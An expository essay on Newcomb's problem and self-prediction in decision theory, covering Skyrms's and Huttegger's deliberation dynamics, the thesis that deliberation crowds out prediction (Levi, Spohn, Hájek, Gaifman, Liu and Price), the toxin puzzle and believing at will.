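Skyrms's definition of ratifiability doesn't require the agent to imagine deciding on one act and performing another. The agent supposes that it performs an act, updates its credence about the box's contents, and then uses that same credence to compare the causal values of all its options. Whichever act it supposes, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

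But an agent that can make this comparison has already separated its acts from the states of the world it can't influence. Skyrms points out that it could then just maximize causal expected value, so the test no longer rescues a purely evidential theory. He values the test instead for what it reveals about agents that know themselves.

Skyrms considers an agent that will learn something and then choose the act with the highest causal value. The agent knows this about itself, and it knows which act it will choose after each thing it could learn. He proves that such an agent is already sure that it will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it must therefore be certain from the outset that it will take both boxes and that the opaque box is empty. The evidential value of one-boxing is then undefined, so it can't conflict with the causal verdict.

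Some problems do not allow an agent this much self-knowledge. In a game that Skyrms calls the Mean Demon, a demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose. If the prediction is correct, the agent loses 50 for the first act or 100 for the second; otherwise it loses nothing. If the agent expects to perform either act, the other looks better, so neither is ratifiable and no agent can satisfy the assumptions of the proof. Self-honesty about one's own rationality is consistent in Newcomb's problem partly because two-boxing dominates.

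### Credences that move during deliberation

Eells and Jeffrey both had the end of deliberation in mind. They said less about how an agent gets there. Skyrms supplied a model in which the agent's credence about its own act changes as it thinks. (The model assumes that a deliberating agent can have such a credence, which some philosophers deny.) The credence follows what Huttegger calls Skyrms' law of motion:

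- If taking both boxes currently has the higher evidential value, Cr(A=2) rises.
- If taking one box has the higher value, Cr(A=2) falls.
- If the values are equal, Cr(A=2) stays where it is.

The law is reasonable for an agent that treats its current valuations as the best estimate of its final ones and expects to do what it values most. If thinking changes only Cr(A=2), the agent ends up taking one box, because Cr(full | A=1) stays far above Cr(full | A=2).

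The tickle defence implies that this gap should close as the agent gets to know itself. Skyrms represented this idea with a gap that is wide when the agent is undecided and shrinks continuously to zero as Cr(A=2) approaches 0 or 1.

As an invented example, let the gap be 3.92 × x × (1 − x), where x is Cr(A=2). This gives the familiar 0.98 when x is 0.5. An agent that starts at 0.5 values one-boxing $979,000 more than two-boxing, so x falls and the gap narrows. When x reaches about 0.000255, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts are equally good. If x fell any further, two-boxing would look better and x would rise again. The agent therefore settles at about 1 chance in 3,900 of taking both boxes, and in Skyrms's words is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". It becomes certain of two-boxing only if it starts with x above about 0.9997.

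Skyrms had granted that self-knowledge breaks the connection between the act and the box's contents, but most of his agents still settled close to one-boxing, which was a serious problem for the tickle defence. Eells responded with a model in which the agent feels an urgency to act and so avoids lingering in indecision. Huttegger objects that a tendency to rush or procrastinate is not part of the agent's preferences as evidential decision theory represents them, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. He adds that it isn't clear why urgency should push the agent towards two boxes instead of one.

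### Huttegger's reply

Huttegger keeps the law of motion and changes the assumption about the gap. In Skyrms's model the agent stops thinking as soon as the two acts have equal value, even though its act still carries news about the box. Huttegger asks why a rational agent would stop there, when further reflection might yield more information. He makes the two conditional credences into variables of their own, which move towards each other as deliberation goes on. With c1 for Cr(full | A=1) and c2 for Cr(full | A=2), his "independence dynamics" has three parts:

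- If c1 is greater than c2, c1 falls and c2 rises.
- If c1 is less than c2, c1 rises and c2 falls.
- Once c1 and c2 are equal, they stay equal.

The simplest version starts with a reliable predictor and keeps c1 and c2 adding up to 1. Huttegger doesn't say how fast they approach each other, but suppose that each round of reflection halves the gap:

| Rounds of reflection | c1 | c2 | One box | Both boxes |
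|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.255 | $745,000 | $256,000 |
| 5 | 0.515 | 0.485 | $515,313 | $485,688 |
| 9 | 0.501 | 0.499 | $500,957 | $500,043 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | $500,479 | $500,521 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

For nine rounds the agent becomes more inclined to take one box. At the tenth, the gap drops below 0.001, and the agent then moves towards two-boxing for as long as it deliberates.

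Huttegger argues that deliberation converges on certainty of taking both boxes, except from some starting points on the edge of the model. His argument assumes the law of motion, the independence dynamics, that change is continuous and that nothing else interferes. He uses only the directions in which the credences move, without solving particular equations, so the result covers many models, including ones in which c1 and c2 vary separately. Skyrms's resting point becomes unstable because a little more reflection narrows the gap and makes the agent's credences change again.

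The argument removes Skyrms's obstacle, but the independence dynamics assumes much of what Eells wanted to show. Once c1 and c2 must converge, the extra $1,000 is enough to make the agent prefer both boxes. Huttegger has shown that an evidential agent can reason its way to taking both boxes by plausible steps, provided that reflection keeps weakening the connection between its act and the contents of the box. Whether reflection does this depends on what the predictor knows.

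The agent's final opinion about the opaque box is also strange in the simple version. The agent is certain that it will take both boxes, yet it thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, even though it began by believing that the predictor is 99% accurate. If it trusted its conclusion and still believed in the predictor, it would expect the box to be empty. Huttegger attributes this to the requirement that c1 and c2 add up to 1. Without that requirement, he can add a rule under which an agent that is certain of two-boxing becomes certain that the box is empty. He doesn't insist on that rule, and other final opinions fit his assumptions equally well. Khan observes that the final opinion affects only how much the agent expects to win.

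Khan also shows that the method doesn't make evidential and causal decision theory agree in every case. In *Death in Damascus*, Death has predicted which of two cities Tereza will be in tomorrow and will wait for her there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 and death 0, and fleeing lowers the value of either outcome by 1. Whichever city she leans towards, the other begins to look safer. On James Joyce's causal theory, she should flee with probability 0.474 if she has a random device to decide for her. Huttegger's agent is indifferent when its credences that Death is in Aleppo, given staying and given fleeing, add up to 0.9. If the two credences approach each other at the same speed, their sum never changes. Tereza's start at 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, so both end at 0.5. She then values staying at 5 and fleeing at 4, so she stays. The method could reach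 0.474 only if the two credences changed at exactly the right relative speeds, which Khan finds forced. In Newcomb's problem, the speeds don't matter as long as the gap between the credences eventually closes.

### Influences the agent cannot see

Huttegger accepts that the gap may not close. Deliberation can repeat itself without producing new information, or the agent may believe that the predictor understands the agent's decision-making better than the agent does. He says that an agent acts with *integrity* if its choice depends only on its credences, its values and the decision rule it thinks correct. His reconciliation of the two theories applies to agents that believe they act with integrity. If an agent's act still gives it new information after full reflection, it must think that something besides these three things is influencing its choice, and it may take one box.

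Honesty with oneself can therefore count against two-boxing. An agent may have access to all its conclusions and a calibrated credence about acting on them, but also have good evidence that hidden habits affect its choices and that the predictor can read those habits. It would then be dishonest for the agent to treat its act as no evidence about the prediction, and under the evidential rule it should take one box whenever the remaining gap is more than 0.001. Huttegger thinks such an agent is in an uncomfortable position because it regards itself partly as an observer would. He adds that a causal agent with hidden influences is just as unable to see what determines its choice, but takes both boxes anyway.

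In *Decision*, Jeffrey drew the more radical conclusion that Newcomb's problem may not be a decision problem at all. He imagines that the choice and the prediction are separate draws from one urn, which contains tickets marked "1" (take one box) and "2" (take both) in an unknown proportion. If every proportion is equally likely at first, drawing a "1" raises the chance that the predictor drew one too, and one-boxing has an expected value of $666,667, against $334,333 for taking both. Suppose the agent then learns that nine tickets in ten are marked "1". Its own draw now gives no further evidence about the predictor's, so it values both boxes at $901,000 and one at $900,000. Yet it still has a 90% chance of drawing a "1" and taking one box, because its preference doesn't change the tickets. Jeffrey came to think that people in this position are finding out how their minds are already made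 up.

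## The view that a deliberating agent should not predict its own choice

Skyrms and Huttegger both describe an agent's credence about its own act as rising and falling during deliberation. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent still choosing should have no such credence, and Spohn defended a similar view in 1977. If Levi and Spohn are right, a postulate of self-honesty does not apply to an agent still choosing between one box and two, because the agent has no belief about its choice.

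The crowding-out thesis concerns only an agent's predictions about a choice it is making now. It allows onlookers to predict that choice and the agent to predict its own later choices. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) sets out a different claim, that even someone with full information about a free agent could not always predict what it will do. Unlike the crowding-out thesis, that claim would limit how accurate Newcomb's predictor could be.

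### What the thesis forbids

An *option-credence* is an agent's credence that it will choose a particular one of its present options. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, separates a weak thesis, which forbids option-credences of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, which forbids all option-credences. Another version allows the agent to have option-credences but not to use them in choosing.

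| Version | What it requires of an agent choosing between one box and two | May the agent be 70% confident of taking both? |
|---|---|---|
| No certainty | It must not be certain of either act | Yes |
| No credence | It must have no credence in either act | No |
| No use | It must choose without relying on any such credence | Yes, but the credence is idle |

The weak thesis has many defenders, since someone who is certain what she will choose seems to have nothing left to decide. Levi amends it slightly, because a probability of 1 can fall short of certainty. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will approach one half with probability 1, but sequences in which it doesn't are still possible. In his version, the agent must regard each option as a "serious possibility", meaning that nothing she fully believes rules the option out.

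He also defends the strong thesis, but he concedes that an agent with option-credences need not be incoherent. He says these credences are "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek says that Spohn and the economist Itzhak Gilboa mainly advise modellers not to represent a rational agent as having option-credences. A modeller could follow that advice and still admit that real people form expectations about their own choices. But Hájek thinks that Spohn and Gilboa accept the strong thesis too, and he quotes Spohn's remark that probabilities for things under one's control are "absurd".

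Rabinowicz raises a puzzle about how an agent could lose a credence just by starting to deliberate. Suppose yesterday a woman had good evidence that she would probably accept a job today. This morning she still has the evidence and remembers the estimate she based on it, so it is unclear why deliberating should leave her without one. Rabinowicz suggests that defenders of the thesis could divide the mind into a part that forms beliefs and a part that makes choices. The woman could still predict her choice, but the part of her that chooses could not use the prediction. This solves the puzzle by weakening the thesis, which would now allow a deliberating agent to have a credence about her choice but not to use it in choosing.

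### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn's first argument relies on the traditional view that a person's betting rates measure her credences. A betting rate is the ratio of a bet's price to its prize. If a person is 70% confident of rain, 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, so her betting rate is 0.7.

Suppose an agent is choosing between option X, worth 10 to her, and option Y, worth 9.5. Someone offers her a ticket that costs x and pays S if she chooses Y. If she buys it and chooses Y, she ends up with 9.5 + S − x. She would otherwise choose X and get 10, so she should buy the ticket whenever S − x is more than 0.5.

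| Price x | Prize S | Betting rate x/S | Value of buying the ticket and choosing Y | Should she buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100 | 0.99 | 10.5 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 9.9 | No |

If her bets measured her credence in choosing Y, that credence would have to be at least 0.99, because she buys the first ticket, and at most 0.60, because she refuses the second, which is impossible. Her willingness to bet depends on the gain, S − x, and not on the ratio of price to prize. Spohn concludes that she has no betting rate for Y, and therefore no credence that she will choose it.

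Rabinowicz points out that this reasoning assumes she is certain of her own rationality, because she must be sure that she will choose Y once she has the first ticket. Any doubt about that makes the price of the ticket matter again. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will choose X anyway, the purchase is worth only 0.9 × 10.5 + 0.1 × (10 − 99) = 0.55 to her, and she should refuse it. To buy it, she would have to be about 99.5% sure of choosing Y.

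Levi replies that someone with such doubts does not have "buy the ticket and choose Y" as an option, because he holds that an agent has an option only if it fully believes that choosing the option will bring it about. This demanding requirement is close to Joyce's principle of Efficacy. The betting argument against predicting one's choice therefore assumes that the agent already trusts itself to do what it chooses, so it doesn't apply to Tess, who thinks there is an even chance that she will do something else.

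Levi and Rabinowicz also disagree about which bet should determine the betting rate for an act. Levi quotes Rabinowicz's objection that the rate should come from a bet considered on its own, not in combination with the act. Levi doubts that any such rate exists independently of the context. If the person controls the act, offering her a bet on it gives her new combinations of act and bet to choose from. If she doesn't control it, she can have an ordinary betting rate, but then she isn't deliberating about that act.

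Hájek instead rejects the link between credences and betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it. The bet would make him less likely to fall asleep, and his confidence would drop. *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* draws the same distinction in general terms. Betting odds are dispositions to act, while a credence is a mental state that only partly determines them.

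Hájek's reply seems right. The first ticket raises the value of choosing Y from 9.5 to 10.5, so a woman who had been almost sure to choose X now has good reason to choose Y. Her purchase shows how likely she thinks she is to choose Y with the ticket, but it is almost no evidence of how likely she thought it was before.

### Advice that excludes nothing

Levi has another argument, which also starts from bets but ends with a problem for decision theory itself. In Newcomb's problem, it would run as follows:

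1. An agent judges that taking both boxes is better. Someone offers it a ticket that pays $100 if it takes both.
2. The agent can buy the ticket and take both boxes, so any price up to $100 is acceptable. Its betting rate for taking both is therefore 1.
3. If betting rates measure credences, the agent is certain that it will take both boxes.
4. Taking one box is then no longer a serious possibility, and so, by the weak thesis, it is not an option.
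5. The rule "choose the better option" now has only one option to apply to, and it excludes nothing.

The same reasoning applies to any choice. If an agent has option-credences and uses them to evaluate bets, the options it regards as open are always exactly the ones its decision theory permits. Levi thinks principles of choice should sometimes rule out an option that was really open, so he gives up option-credences.

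According to Levi, Rabinowicz objected that this would prove too much, because an agent with two equally good options would have to be certain of choosing each of them. Levi answers that the agent's preferences then determine a betting rate of 1 for choosing one or the other, but no rate for either option alone.

Hájek questions several steps in Levi's argument. A rational agent can doubt its own rationality, and it may be sure that it will choose rationally before it has worked out which choice that is. A chess player might be certain that she will play the best move she can find before she knows which move it is. Levi could restrict the argument to ideally rational agents that see the answer at once, but Hájek replies that these agents would not need to deliberate.

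His most effective objection is that an option can be open to someone who is certain he won't take it. A man who is certain that he will order red wine can still get white by asking the waiter, even though the white is unavailable in Levi's sense because his beliefs rule it out. Similarly, the agent with the two boxes may be certain that it will take both, but it could take just one instead, and a decision theory can rank that act as worse. The rule therefore still excludes an act that the agent can perform, even though the agent does not expect to perform it.

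### Whether option-credences have a use

Spohn's second argument, which does not mention bets, is that a person decides based on what she thinks each act would lead to and how much she would like the results. She chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is that she will choose it. Nobody could work out her option-credences from her preferences or choices, so Spohn concludes that a decision model should leave them out.

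The causal calculation for Newcomb's problem partly supports this view, since its verdict doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its own act. But Hájek lists theories that use option-credences, the agent's credences about which option it will choose. Jeffrey's evidential theory defines a conditional credence as a ratio with the probability of the act in the denominator, and Skyrms's model of deliberation consists largely of changes in option-credences. Spohn wrote before Skyrms published that model. Hájek adds that a credence can record a person's uncertainty even if it doesn't affect her decision.

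Rabinowicz thinks that evidential decision theory could do without an agent's credences about its own choice by treating conditional credences as basic. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent could have a credence of 0.99 that the opaque box is full given that it takes one box, but no credence that it will take one box. Game theory might be harder to revise. The common prior in Aumann's theorem assigns a probability to every combination of the players' actions, which implies a probability for each player's own actions. Rabinowicz suggests that for many purposes players need only believe that the *other* players are rational, but he is unsure whether results that depend on a common prior would still hold.

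He also shows how option-credences can come back indirectly. If an agent has conditional credences about the box given its act, and also about its act given the contents of the box, together they determine how likely it is to perform the act. Suppose that the agent thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time given either act, and also given either prediction. With x for Cr(A=1) and c for Cr(full), this gives two equations:

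x = 0.99c + 0.01(1 − c)

c = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x)

The only solution is x = c = 0.5. An agent with these four conditional credences must be evenly divided about what it will do.

Levi uses a related point to argue that Newcomb's problem, as people often state it, is not a proper decision problem. In his formulation, the predictor's reliability is the probability of the *choice* given the *prediction*. The evidential calculation needs the probability of the prediction given the choice. To convert one into the other, the agent must have a credence about what the predictor predicted, which commits it to an option-credence. If 99% of predictions of each kind come true, the evidential values depend on that credence:

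| Credence that the predictor predicted one box | Resulting Cr(A=1) | Cr(full), given one box | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $1,102 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | $989 | $1,000 |

In the bottom row, the evidential rule recommends taking both boxes, although the predictor's forecasts are as reliable as in the top row. So the objection is serious for this version of the problem. But it doesn't affect Neal's preferred reading, which gives the predictor's accuracy separately for one-boxers and two-boxers. An evidential agent then needs no option-credence, and Levi accepts theories that evaluate options in this way.

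A ban on option-credences would also rule out other credences. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about going to Iraq, he can't have one about whether she will worry. In Newcomb's problem, the agent couldn't have a credence about whether the opaque box contains the million, because that credence, combined with the predictor's accuracy, would fix a credence about the agent's own choice. The agent could still take both boxes on grounds of dominance, but it couldn't calculate its expected winnings.

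### Gaifman's ban on circular reasons

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, reaches the strong thesis without any premise about bets. He starts with the Liar, a sentence that describes itself as false. If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. To find out whether a sentence about another sentence is true, one has to examine the other sentence. With the Liar, this leads back to the Liar itself, so Gaifman concludes that there are no conditions under which it would be true. "This sentence is true" produces no contradiction, but it has the same defect.

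Choices can be circular in a similar way. Adam may take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. Mr. Z., whom he trusts completely, promises him an extra $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, so Adam considers it. But taking one box to win $100 would be rational, so he would not get the bonus. Taking both boxes now looks irrational, but doing that to win the bonus would be rational too. Whichever he chooses for the sake of the bonus, he will immediately wish he had chosen the other.

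Gaifman's *acyclicity principle* rules out this reasoning. An agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to any of the options, but not in any essential way to the agent's own choosing. The exception is signalling to others, as when someone meets a friend at the airport to show that she cares enough to come. Mr. Z.'s promise depends on how Adam chooses, so Adam must leave it out of his deliberation and take the $20. The promise still has a definite meaning for everyone else, and Adam would get the bonus if he took one box on a whim.

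A second story connects the principle to prediction. Clive asks Eve for a loan of $1,000. Cassandra, an expert with a good record, warns Eve that Clive probably won't repay it, and adds that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve combines Cassandra's opinion with her own, giving Cassandra's a weight of 0.8. With Gaifman's figures, lending then has an expected value of −0.86, so she should refuse. But if she refuses, one of Cassandra's predictions will have failed, so Cassandra's weight drops to 0.7 and the expected value of lending rises to +0.36. If Eve lends the money, Cassandra's record improves and lending looks bad again. To escape the loop, Eve has to ignore the prediction about her own choice, though she can still use Cassandra's opinion of Clive.

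Gaifman holds that any estimate of how likely one is to choose an option refers to one's own choosing, so the principle rules out option-credences during deliberation. On his account, someone who seems to have such a credence, such as a person who says she will probably accept a job, is treating part of herself as a partner who acts on feeling and whose tendencies she has observed. That would also fairly describe Eells's agent, which infers what is in the box from its own inclinations.

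Gaifman applies the principle to Newcomb's problem by separating choices from "given-world events", which the agent thinks its choice has no bearing on. The agent must treat the two as statistically independent. If the contents of the box are a given-world event, then Cr(full | A=1) must equal Cr(full | A=2), and the agent should take both boxes. If they are not, the usual evidential reasoning isn't circular, and the agent should take only one box.

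Gaifman takes one box. He imagines a player who has repeatedly watched one-boxers get rich, and doubts she could still say that her choice has no bearing on what she will find. When causality conflicts with the agent's sense that she can affect the outcome, he writes, "agency wins". But a causal theorist can accept the acyclicity principle, hold that an act has a bearing only on what it can cause, and so take both boxes. The principle favours neither answer, because the choice depends on how the agent classifies the contents of the box.

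This view restricts how a one-boxer may argue. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gaifman rejects the argument that identical twins should cooperate because they reason alike, since each twin would be treating his own choosing as a reason. He also thinks the predictor story adds an unnecessary circle to Newcomb's problem. An agent may reason that people who take one box find a million in it. The agent may not reason that it has concluded "one box", that the predictor foresaw this conclusion, and that it should therefore take one box, because this argument, unlike the first, uses D as a premise.

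### Slezak's diagnosis

Gaifman thinks a rational agent can escape the circle and choose. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argues that Newcomb's problem has no right answer because it is a Liar paradox in disguise. The predictor seems to be a second player, but it only reflects the agent's own decision back to it. Slezak compares the problem to an Escher staircase, which looks like a possible object until one tries to follow it all the way round. He sets out the hidden structure in two statements:

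- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Substituting the second into the first gives "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose", which has the same form as the Liar.

The two statements do contradict each other, but the first is not part of Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer hopes to do what the predictor foresaw, and a two-boxer takes both boxes whatever the prediction was. Only an agent determined to prove the predictor wrong fits Slezak's schema, and such an agent cannot make a self-fulfilling prediction. The two statements also require a predictor that is never wrong, whereas the predictor in Slezak's version is right 95% of the time. The schema therefore describes an attempt to outwit the predictor, which may well be what makes the problem feel paradoxical to some people, but it gives no reason to think that one-boxing and two-boxing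 are both wrong.

Slezak also suggests building the predictor. Scalp recordings show electrical activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding to act. A computer could detect that activity and fill or empty the box before the person is aware of having chosen. But if the activity is part of the decision, as Slezak's account implies, the decision would determine what is in the box. As in Spohn's graph, a causal theorist could recommend deciding to take one box without paradox.

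### Treating a choice as one's own

Many people are drawn to the thesis for a simpler reason: they think that predicting one's own choice means looking at oneself from the outside. In a version that Hájek takes from the philosopher Jennie Louise, a deliberating person assumes that her reasons can move her to act, while a person who predicts herself assumes that she is an object pushed around by causes beyond her control. Hájek denies that predicting oneself requires this assumption. His friends can predict what he will order without thinking of him as a mere object, and they may even do it by imagining his reasons. He sees no reason why he can't do the same, especially since he knows more about his own inclinations than they do.

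Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, replies that Hájek has missed the most plausible version of the view by concentrating on easy choices such as red or white wine. She compares two cases from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. In one, a woman is thinking of running a marathon and has kept 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. In the other, she would certainly do the training, but she has only a 30% chance of winning a place through a lottery. A bookie should offer the same odds on her running in both cases, but the woman should not treat them alike, because she controls whether she trains and not whether she wins the lottery.

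Vavova concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction but does not rule it out. Statistics about failure remain useful, since a smoker who knows how hard it is to quit can arrange support first. She suggests two ways to represent the difference. The woman might be more confident of running than her record warrants when the outcome is up to her, or she might have the same estimate whether or not it is up to her but regard it as less secure when it is.

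Explaining the contrast between the two marathons doesn't require either proposal. The woman could have a credence of 0.3 in both cases and still notice that trying harder could raise her chances only in the first. Vavova also says that deliberation complicates prediction only to the extent that the act is difficult, and picking up one box or two is easy. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) similarly concludes that the arguments against self-prediction do not justify banning it completely from deliberation, but that what a person would ideally do keeps some weight even if she expects to fall short.

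### Liu and Price's valid core

Hájek's general objection is that gaps in an agent's credences conflict with standard rules for revising them. Suppose that at noon he is 50% confident that he will choose red wine, and he knows he will be deliberating about it at seven. According to the strong thesis, his credence will vanish at seven and reappear once he has decided, even though he may get no new evidence at either time. This also violates Reflection, because at seven he will have no credence for his noon credence to match.

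Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that gaps of this kind are common and harmless. Their title plays on Hájek's name for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". In one example, the detective Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now walking round the garden thinking it over. A constable who reported that she is 75% confident would mislead his superior, because her opinion is suspended until she finishes. Liu and Price conclude that if Reflection forbids her from foreseeing such a gap, nobody should take the principle so literally.

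They admit that one could describe Marple differently. Her old credence might still be stored in her mind, marked as under review. Whether this counts as a credence is partly a matter of terminology, and if the word is used broadly enough, a deliberating agent obviously can have option-credences. Marple also differs from Hájek at dinner, since she has found new evidence and he may have none.

The part of the thesis they defend rests on what philosophers call *transparency*. A person asked whether she believes it is raining usually looks at the sky rather than inspecting her own mind. Similarly, if someone asks her what she is going to do while she is still deciding, she naturally considers what *to* do. Her special access to her intentions comes from making up her mind, so she has no such information to consult until she has decided. This addresses Hájek's point that a person should know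 more about her own choice than onlookers do. An onlooker can forecast her choice, but her own forecast would no longer count once she decided, just as a spectator's guess about a tennis shot no longer counts once the players have asked the umpiring system for a ruling.

This explains why a person's forecast of her own choice has no authority over that choice, but it's less clear that she can't have the forecast. While she waits for the ruling, she may be 70% confident that the ball was out, and Liu and Price allow that, on some understandings of "credence", she can have a credence about her own decision too. The valid part of the view is therefore closer to the claim that a deliberating agent has no use for a credence about her choice than to the claim that she can't have one.

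### Belief after the choice is closed

Even defenders of the strong thesis allow an agent to have credences about its act once it has finished deliberating. Gaifman agrees with Levi that knowing one's choice ends deliberation. A self-honesty postulate that applies only from that point on is therefore compatible with the strong thesis. Once an agent has concluded D=2 and stopped deliberating, access and trust can require it to be at least 99% confident that it will take both boxes.

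The postulate can partly survive this view, because an agent's trust in its own conclusions is a conditional credence, and both Rabinowicz and Hájek argue that conditional credences can exist where unconditional ones don't. An agent that is still choosing can be 99% confident that it will take both boxes *if* it concludes that it will. It can't also have a credence about which conclusion it will reach, because the two together would give it an option-credence. The earlier formulas for the gain from concluding "one box" satisfy this restriction, since the evidential formula contains only p, q1 and q2, and the credence c cancels out of the causal one. Skyrms's and Huttegger's models violate it because they require an option-credence at every step.

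The thesis also makes it harder to profit from one's own honesty. The player described by Viger and colleagues tries to do this by convincing herself that she will take one box and then taking both. When she wonders whether to take the thousand as well, she starts to deliberate again, and on the strong thesis she must give up her credence that she will take one box. If the predictor tracks acts, she must also give up her confidence that the million is there. Dominance still favours taking both boxes, but she can no longer count on leaving with $1,001,000.

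## Whether an agent can disbelieve its own reasoning

An agent that has deliberated and concluded "one box" could apparently still decline to believe that it will take one box. If any agent could do this, a model would have little reason to assume that agents trust their own reasoning. But agents might decline for very different reasons, such as expecting to profit from the disbelief, having a poor record of acting on their conclusions, or habitually doing the opposite of whatever they predict.

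### Planning to abandon a conclusion

In Newcomb's problem, an agent might plan to conclude "one box", so that the predictor fills the opaque box, and then take both. If the agent expects to carry out this plan, it has concluded "one box" (D=1) but believes it will take both (A=2), so it doesn't trust its conclusion.

The toxin puzzle isolates the question of whether anyone could follow this plan. In the original version, from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a woman can earn $1 million by intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she is then free to change her mind.

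Her first idea is to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow. But someone who plans to drop an intention doesn't have it, and Kavka says that at most she intends *to intend* to drink. She could give herself a separate reason to drink, for instance by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't, but the contract forbids outside incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. She even looks for the kind of evidence that persuades one-boxers, hoping to learn that earlier winners were the people who drank. It turns out that nobody has had the offer before. (In Kavka's alternative ending, past winners drank less often than past losers.)

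Kavka attributes the agent's difficulty to the fact that intentions rest on reasons for acting. She has strong reason to *intend* to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, because drinking would make her ill and earn her nothing. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form the intention just by deciding to, though some disagree. Spohn argues that causal decision theory can justify drinking the toxin, but this doesn't defend an agent who intends to drink it while planning not to.

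The same difficulty arises for a player who wants to conclude "one box" while planning to take both. If her conclusion is a decision, she hasn't decided on one box. If it is a forecast, she can reach "one box" only by ignoring her plan, which is her best evidence about what she will do. Either way, she believes her honest conclusion, that she will take both boxes, and has merely rehearsed the thought "one box" to influence the predictor.

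*Examining boxing and toxin* (Goldstein 2003) describes such a player as in torment. She wants to have a one-boxer's temperament when the predictor makes its forecast, and then to undergo an *unplanned* change of temperament when she chooses. If she plans the change, the predictor can detect the plan. If the change takes her by surprise, she believed her conclusion until she reached for the second box. She is like Fay, who trusted her conclusion and failed to act on it.

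### Believing at will

A player might skip the plan and try to change the belief directly. Having concluded that she will take both boxes, she would simply choose to believe that she will take one. Kavka thought this was impossible too, and compared it with choosing an intention. The best-known argument against it comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, quotes at length. Williams thought it a mere accident of human biology that people can't blush at will, but he thought there was a deeper obstacle to believing at will. Applied to the player, his argument runs as follows:

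1. Before the attempt, she is trying to acquire the belief "I will take one box" whether or not it is true. It is unclear how she could regard the result as a belief, since beliefs are supposed to represent reality.
2. After the attempt, she can't regard the belief as true while also knowing that she acquired it at will.
3. If she can believe things at will, she must know that she can. But she could never know, of any belief she now holds, that she acquired it in this way.

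A Harvard course handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), identifies several gaps in the argument. The phrase "willing a belief irrespective of its truth" is ambiguous. It could mean willing a state of mind that has no concern for truth, which would not be a belief, or willing an ordinary belief for reasons unrelated to its truth, which is less obviously impossible. The third step is also doubtful, because people know that they forget things even though nobody can know of a particular fact that he has forgotten it and still can't recall it. The handout concedes that forgetting may be a poor comparison because it isn't an action.

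Jonathan Bennett invented a community, Credam, to show that Williams's argument fails. Credamites occasionally will themselves to believe something and immediately forget that they did so. They can do this only when the belief already had some evidence in its favour and the forgetting wouldn't disrupt many of their other beliefs. If someone later tells a Credamite that he willed a belief, he either rejects the report or loses the belief. Yet each Credamite knows that he sometimes believes at will, because he knows what his community is like. Bennett still thought Williams's conclusion was right. In *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, he suspects that something deeper than the contingent powers of our minds rules out voluntary belief.

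Hieronymi replies that Credamites *make themselves* believe rather than believing at will, and that other people also do this, only more slowly. Someone who wants to believe that the lights in her office are on can flip the switch. Flipping the switch is a voluntary act that results in a belief, but the believing is not itself an act. A person who believes something is answerable for whether it is true, and the advantages of believing it don't bear on its truth.

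A player who has concluded "both" could try either method. She could change her decision and actually take one box, which is the equivalent of flipping the switch, and her conclusion, belief and act would then all agree. The Credamite method would instead make her forget that she had concluded "both". Like Ada, who could not remember her conclusion, she would then lack access to her reasoning, but she wouldn't distrust it. The method probably wouldn't work if she began 99% sure of taking both boxes, because Credamites can't override evidence that one-sided.

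Disbelief at will therefore doesn't defeat the postulate. The player either ends up believing her conclusion or no longer knows what it was, so she never chooses to doubt a conclusion she still knows.

### Believing that one believes

People can also be wrong about what they believe, which is the main point the essay on perfect predictors makes about sincerity. The essay describes a program that prints "I will 1-box" and then takes both boxes, and it gives a human version. A man who has always called himself a one-boxer waits until the predictor has gone, takes both boxes and finds only $1,000. He protests that he has always believed in one-boxing, but a friend tells him that he only believed that he believed in it. The essay also gives the opposite case, in which a student of causal decision theory has always said she would take both boxes and then finds herself taking one.

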